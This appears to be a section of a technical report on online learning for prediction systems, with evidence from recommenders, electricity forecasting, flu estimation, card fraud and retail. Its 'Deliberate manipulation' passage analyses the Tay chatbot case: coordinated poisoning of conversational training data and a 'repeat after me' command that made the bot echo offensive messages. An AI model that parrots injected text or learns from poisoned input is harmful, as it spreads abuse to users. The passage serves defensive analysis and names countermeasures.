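A recommender agent holds a conversation with the user instead of producing a single list. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, the 2026 study cited earlier for its count of forgotten sessions, trains such an agent to learn from its own conversations. The agent recommends one item at a time from a list of 20, gives a reason, and receives a reply from a second language model that plays the user. A session lasts at most five turns.

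After each session, the agent writes a short general lesson. The system replays the original decision with the lesson provided and keeps the lesson only if the right item appears earlier than before. In the last step, two copies of the agent continue the same new conversation. One is given a relevant lesson and the right answer, and the other is trained to match its output without either, which moves the knowledge into the parameters. The updated agent produces the conversations for the next round, so each round's training data depend on the previous update.

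The table shows how often each system's final recommendation was the item that the user had actually chosen:

| System | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, a conventional recommender | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| RecoWorld, an agent trained on rewards | 12.5% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| The new agent | 19.0% | 15.8% | 27.1% |

The new agent's results improved over six rounds on all three datasets. The comparison with SASRec puts SASRec at a disadvantage, because the 19 wrong items in each list were the ones SASRec itself had ranked highest. The study has no comparison with the same agent trained once on all six blocks of data, so the improvement may come from more data rather than from learning in rounds.

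A more basic limitation is that no real user took part. The simulated user poorly predicted which items real users would want, with an F1 score of only 0.18 to 0.29 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). It also learned alongside the recommender, so the two models might increasingly agree without serving people better, although the recorded choices in the training data provide some protection against this.

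### Deliberate manipulation

Users who know that a system learns from them can try to mislead it. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, classifies the case as poisoning. By its account, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a group of users coordinated to corrupt them.

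There is little public evidence for this. Snopes (2016) quotes Tay's official site, which promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but this does not show what changed inside the system. Walker (2016) reported that Tay also had a simpler flaw. It would repeat anything after a user wrote "repeat after me". The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that this flaw, not learning, explains the episode. It cites The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies of users' words.

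Some offensive replies came without such a command. In one, Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a remark about Hitler. But a chatbot can produce a reply like that from its original training data or from stored phrases, without any update to its parameters. Tay is therefore only weak evidence about online learning, though it clearly shows the risk of releasing a chatbot without adequate filters.

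The risk to an online learner is easier to show with click fraud. Suppose someone wants to raise an ad's estimated click rate from 5% to 10% with a run of fake clicks, each on a new impression:

| Estimate | Fake clicks needed | Genuine impressions before half the effect is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Online, memory of 100 impressions | 6 | 70 |
| Online, memory of 2,200 impressions | 120 | 1,500 |
| Average of the last 10,000 impressions | 530 | 9,700 |

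An estimate with a short memory is easy to distort but recovers quickly, so an attacker has to keep up the attack. An operator can limit the damage by removing suspicious traffic before training, as Yandex Music does, and by capping how much each account can contribute. Rollback can undo an attack, but only after someone has noticed it.

Manipulation does not require fake data or coordination. Perdomo and colleagues consider loan applicants who change the facts that a bank's model uses, for example by closing some of their credit lines, without becoming any less likely to default. In their model, each applicant shifts an input by

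new value = old value − ε · (the model's weight on that input)

Applicants change an input more when the bank gives it more weight, and a larger ε means they can change it more easily. If ε is small enough to meet the earlier condition, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the applicants' altered behaviour. If an input is very easy to change, retraining may never settle, and the bank would do better to rely on facts that applicants cannot easily change.

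## Results in other kinds of behavioural prediction

Most of the evidence so far comes from advertising and recommendation. Engineers use similar methods to forecast electricity demand, estimate flu activity from web searches, detect card fraud and plan retail stock. In these fields, new outcomes usually arrive more slowly than clicks, and updates run daily or weekly.

### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

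France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. Demand for electricity fell, and the daily pattern of use became similar to a normal Saturday's. Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main supplier, forecast demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, such as temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand. The average forecast error is normally about 1%, but it was around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

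Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, kept the curves and changed only how much each one counts. They multiplied each curve's output f by a coefficient θ, and a Kalman filter updated the coefficients whenever a new day's demand became known. With a single curve, the update is

K = P·f / (P·f² + σ²)

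θ ← θ + K · (actual demand − θ·f)

P ← P · (1 − K·f) + Q

Here P is the uncertainty in the filter's estimate of θ, σ² is the variance of ordinary daily noise, and Q is the assumed variance of the daily change in θ.

Suppose the curve gives 60 gigawatts, θ is 1, σ is 1 gigawatt, and actual demand is 54 gigawatts. If the filter's uncertainty about θ is 2% (P = 0.0004), it corrects 59% of the error, and its next forecast is 56.5 gigawatts. If the uncertainty is 0.2%, it corrects 1.4% of the error, and its next forecast is 59.9 gigawatts.

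Q therefore controls how quickly the filter discounts old data. If Q is zero, P shrinks as data accumulate, and the filter adapts more and more slowly, as methods do when their learning rates can only fall. If Q is small but positive and f is always 1, K settles near √(Q/σ²), the best step size found earlier for tracking a drifting click rate.

Obst and colleagues trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019. The table shows the average percentage error of several versions:

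| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q > 0 | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Q = 0, reset at lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Q > 0, reset at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Further training of the curves | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

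Updating with an unlimited memory barely improved predictions in the first month, because a few days of lockdown data had little weight against years of data on normal behaviour. The reset, which set Q very high for one step at the start of the lockdown, made a much larger difference. It increased the filter's uncertainty about every coefficient, so the filter re-estimated them quickly. After that, it hardly mattered whether Q was zero.

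The reset required someone to specify when behaviour had changed. That is realistic for a lockdown, which a government announces, but not for most changes in taste. Without the reset, the filter reduced the fixed model's error by 24% in the first month instead of 43%. All versions used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their errors in live use would be somewhat higher.

No updating method can learn from a lockdown before it begins, so Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the lockdown had changed the coefficients of an Italian model and applied the same changes, scaled for the difference in demand, to the French model. On the first two days, this version's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the filter with a reset. It was much worse than the fixed model in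 the later period, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The weighted combination gave more weight to whichever methods had recently done well. One of the methods it combined was the original model with every day treated as a Saturday. That model's own error in the first month was 6.09%, but adding it reduced the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

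### The energy crisis of 2022–23

French electricity demand changed again in the autumn of 2022, when prices were very high and the government asked people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that demand between 10 October and 1 March was 10.6% below what temperature and the calendar would predict. The transition took about five weeks, much longer than in the lockdown.

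One study compared forecasting methods from September 2022 to February 2023, with and without an index of how many people were at work as an input. The telephone company Orange derived the index from its mobile network.

| Method | Error without the work index | Error with the work index |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Kalman filter, Q > 0 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
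| Weighted combination | 1.8% | 1.6% |

For the additive model, updating helped far more than adding the index as an input. The index shows when fewer people are at work, but presumably not how far they have turned down the heating at home. Adding the index also reduced the error of every updated version.

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, tested another method on the same six months. This method also multiplies the curves by changing coefficients, but it assumes that the coefficients vary smoothly over time and calculates them directly. Updating halved the error compared with the fixed version, from 3.0% to 1.5%. The fixed version overestimated demand throughout the energy-saving period, and updating removed most of this bias. The researchers tuned the updated version on data from the first lockdown, so its settings already suited a sharp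 fall in demand.

### A fixed network that beat an updated model

The gain from updating was smaller once demand had settled. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) forecast French demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. They trained every model except Chronos-2 on data up to the end of 2023. Chronos-2 is a large network that its developers had trained on many other series, and it adapts only through the recent data it receives as input.

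| Model | Updated during the test? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | No | 1,504 MW |
| Additive model with Kalman filter | Yes | 1,280 MW |
| SigAdapt without Kalman filter | Only the weights of its component models | 1,260 MW |
| SigAdapt | Yes | 1,168 MW |
| TiDE, a neural network | No | 1,205 MW |
| Chronos-2 | No | 1,774 MW |

Updating the additive model with a Kalman filter reduced its error by 15%. But TiDE, whose parameters stayed fixed for two and a half years, was significantly more accurate than the updated additive model. Only SigAdapt, the new method, had a lower error than TiDE, and that difference could be due to chance.

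SigAdapt's advantage over the additive model comes largely from its inputs. It summarises the path of temperature and demand over windows of 2 to 168 days, which matters because buildings take time to cool down. A linear model uses these summaries, a Kalman filter adjusts their effects, and a weighted average combines the windows. Replacing the summaries with simple inputs raised the error by 39%, while removing the Kalman filter raised it by 8%.

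TiDE's parameters were fixed, but it received recent demand with every forecast. Drobac and colleagues did not test an updated version of TiDE, so it is unclear whether updating would have improved it further. However, an operator with an old additive model would have gained more from replacing it than from updating it.

Models without updates also did better in some of the other tests. Chronos-2 beat SigAdapt on demand in six European countries, where temperature explains little of the variation, and on electricity prices, where sudden spikes caused most of SigAdapt's errors.

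### Flu estimates from web searches

American health authorities publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like symptoms, but the figures arrive one to three weeks late. Google Flu Trends estimated the current share from the number of searches for selected terms. In the 2012–13 season its estimates were far too high.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes three weaknesses in the original design of Google Flu Trends. The model did not update as new official figures arrived during a season. It combined all search terms into a single number, so it could not adjust when one term became a worse guide to illness than the others. It also did not account for flu's regular seasonal pattern.

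Their method, ARGO, estimates this week's flu activity as

y_t = μ + Σ α_j · y_(t−j) + Σ β_i · X_i,t

where y_t is flu activity on a transformed scale, the first sum covers the previous 52 weeks, and the second covers the volumes X of 100 search terms. Every week, ARGO calculates all the coefficients again from the latest 104 weeks. In this report's terms, that is retraining on a sliding window, not online learning.

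ARGO has 153 coefficients to estimate from 104 weekly figures, so ordinary regression would fail. An L1 penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, as it does with the weights in Google's advertising model. On average ARGO used only 14 of the 100 search terms in a given week.

The table shows each method's typical error as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's official figure:

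| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Latest three official figures, refitted weekly | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends and the latest three figures, refitted weekly | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| An earlier method with weekly refitting | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Repeating last week's figure would have had less than half the error of Google Flu Trends over the whole period. In the 2012–13 season, this baseline also beat every method except ARGO. Comparison with the same kind of baseline revealed the weak results on the Electricity benchmark, but here ARGO does better than the baseline.

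The comparison does not show how much weekly refitting contributed, because Yang and colleagues did not test a version of ARGO with fixed coefficients. The three other refitted methods used the same two-year window as ARGO, so ARGO's lead over them must come from its inputs or how it selects them.

There is some indirect evidence that refitting mattered. When searches surged in the 2012–13 season, ARGO was off by one week on the timing of the peak, and Google Flu Trends by about four. ARGO also underestimated the start of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the normal season, but it corrected this a week later by giving less weight to past flu figures and more to searches.

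### Card fraud

Fraud detection has plenty of data but few quick labels. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how a typical system obtains them. A classifier ranks the day's transactions by risk, and investigators telephone the holders of the most suspicious cards. Investigators learn of other frauds only when customers complain. If nobody disputes a transaction for a set period, such as a month, the system treats it as genuine.

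The quick labels are few and unrepresentative. With 330,000 transactions a day, 100 alerts would cover only 0.03% of them. Perhaps 23% of those alerts would be fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% of all transactions. The model's ranking also determines which cases receive a quick label, so a new type of fraud that it ranks low will not receive one.

If an operator pools all the labels, the old ones outweigh the new. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier on the investigators' recent findings and another on the complete but older data, then combine their predictions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same design, with an adjustable weight for each classifier. In tests on more than 75 million transactions over three years, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found separate training particularly effective. They note that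 even a system with a steady flow of findings usually updates its classifier only once a day, because it needs to collect enough findings to learn from.

Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues measured the value of updates more directly in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (2021). They used 50 million online purchases from the payments company Worldline and assumed every label arrived after seven days. All versions used the same neural network and began with about two months of data. Retraining always used the latest two months of data, while incremental updating used only the new data.

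The table covers 70 test days. The middle column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a ranking finds most frauds with few false alarms. A random ranking would score about 0.2%.

| Update method | Area under the curve | Frauds per 100 alerts | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.4 | – |
| Retrained every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2 | 91 seconds |
| Retrained daily | 10.0% | 22.8 | 95 seconds |
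| Updated every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3 | 42 seconds |
| Updated every 7 days | 10.3% | 23.0 | 10 seconds |
| Updated daily | 10.2% | 23.2 | 0.5 seconds |

Daily retraining and daily updating were equally accurate by the study's statistical test. Updating did not require the operator to store two months of sensitive data. It was also faster, although retraining took only a minute and a half.

Monthly updating achieved most of the possible gain, while monthly retraining was no better than leaving the model unchanged. Both schedules produced models of the same age, so freshness cannot explain all the results. The updated model may have done better because it kept what it had learned from earlier months. It may also have benefited from more training in total.

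Investigators would have noticed a smaller difference than the middle column suggests. The model updated daily found about three more frauds per 100 alerts than the fixed model. A combination of ten updated networks, trained to make different errors, found another three.

### Retail sales: little gain from retraining

Retailers often retrain their forecasting models whenever new sales figures arrive. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested whether this is worthwhile. The study used daily sales of 28,298 product-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers. Zanotti trained ten types of model and varied the time between retrainings from one week to one year.

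Retraining less often hardly affected the accuracy of forecasts of average sales. The differences between retraining schedules were not statistically significant on the Walmart data, and less frequent retraining improved accuracy on the weekly data. Where errors rose, they rose by less than 5% for most models, even without any retraining during the year.

Zanotti attributes this to stable demand. The design of the test probably contributed too. The forecasts used recent sales as inputs, so a model with fixed parameters could still respond when a product became more popular. Each retraining also used the full sales history, and another week adds at most 1% to a history of two years or more. A model trained on a short recent window might have changed more. The test also included only products with at least two or three years of sales, so it left out new products, for which a fixed model would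 have the least training data.

Retraining did matter for forecasts of the range of likely sales, which retailers rely on to decide how much spare stock to hold. On the Walmart data, these forecasts became less accurate as the time between retrainings increased, whichever model Zanotti used. A model can therefore still predict average sales well while its uncertainty estimates go out of date.

### Snap's weekly updates

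Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses models to predict how much an advertisement will change a particular user's behaviour. In *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework*, Shi, Grotts and colleagues (2025) train one model on users in the treatment groups of past experiments and another on users in the control groups, then estimate the effect as the difference between the two predictions.

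No user can be in both groups, so the true effect on an individual is unknown. Snap instead ranks users by predicted effect and checks whether the experiment had a larger effect on those near the top. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

Shi and colleagues compared weekly retraining with weekly incremental updating on 18 production models. Results were similar at first, but after two weeks the incrementally updated models scored higher, and in some weeks their average score was more than twice that of the retrained models. They conclude that incremental training makes good use of both old and recent data.

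Both sets of models received new data every week, so the test does not show whether weekly updates are better than monthly ones or none. It also does not separate the benefit of recent data from that of more data, though more data is unlikely to explain such an early lead. If both sets began with the 90-day window that worked best in another of Snap's tests, two more weeks would increase the data by only about 16%. Another possible explanation, as in the fraud study, is that the updated models had more training.

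A test by Snap suggests that old data can be harmful. When the company extended the data window from 90 to 180 days without changing the other selection rules, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Incremental updating may avoid this problem because the newest data come last and have the most influence.

### Comparison across fields

| Case | Speed of change | Delay before outcomes are known | New data | Measured effect |
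|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2020 lockdown | Days | About a day | One value a day for each of 48 models | Error fell from 4.8% to 3.7%, or to 2.7% with a reset |
| Electricity, 2022–23 crisis | About five weeks | About a day | Same | Error fell from 3.5% to 1.9% |
| Electricity, 2024–26 | No sudden break reported | Up to two days | Same | Error fell by 15%, but a fixed network did better |
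| Flu | Weeks | One to three weeks | One value a week | No fixed version of ARGO for comparison |
| Card fraud | Daily, according to the study | A week in the test | About 330,000 transactions a day | Three more frauds per 100 alerts, with daily retraining about as good |
| Retail sales | Slow | A day to a week | Tens of thousands of products | Little gain for average sales |
| Snap | Not measured | Until an experiment ends | Hundreds of millions of users | No fixed version for comparison |

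Updating helped most clearly when behaviour changed sharply and outcomes arrived quickly. In both French crises, it removed more than 40% of the additive model's error, although it needed a reset in the lockdown. It removed 15% in the calmer period that followed, and in retail there was little error to remove.

Slow labels limit the benefit of frequent updates. In the fraud test, where labels were a week old, updating every seven days was as accurate as updating every day. Labels take even longer in credit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for consumer loans at 12 to 36 months, because a lender must wait for the loan to end. A lender that waited for final outcomes would learn nothing about borrowers in a two-month lockdown until long after it had ended. Missed payments would give an earlier signal, but they would need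 the same kinds of correction as incomplete purchase data.

The amount of data determines how much of a model an operator can safely change. The French forecasters had one new value a day, so they kept the curves fixed and adjusted about ten coefficients. ARGO had one new value a week and could estimate its coefficients only with a strong penalty. Worldline had enough transactions to update an entire neural network every day, but only about 650 of its 330,000 daily transactions were fraudulent.
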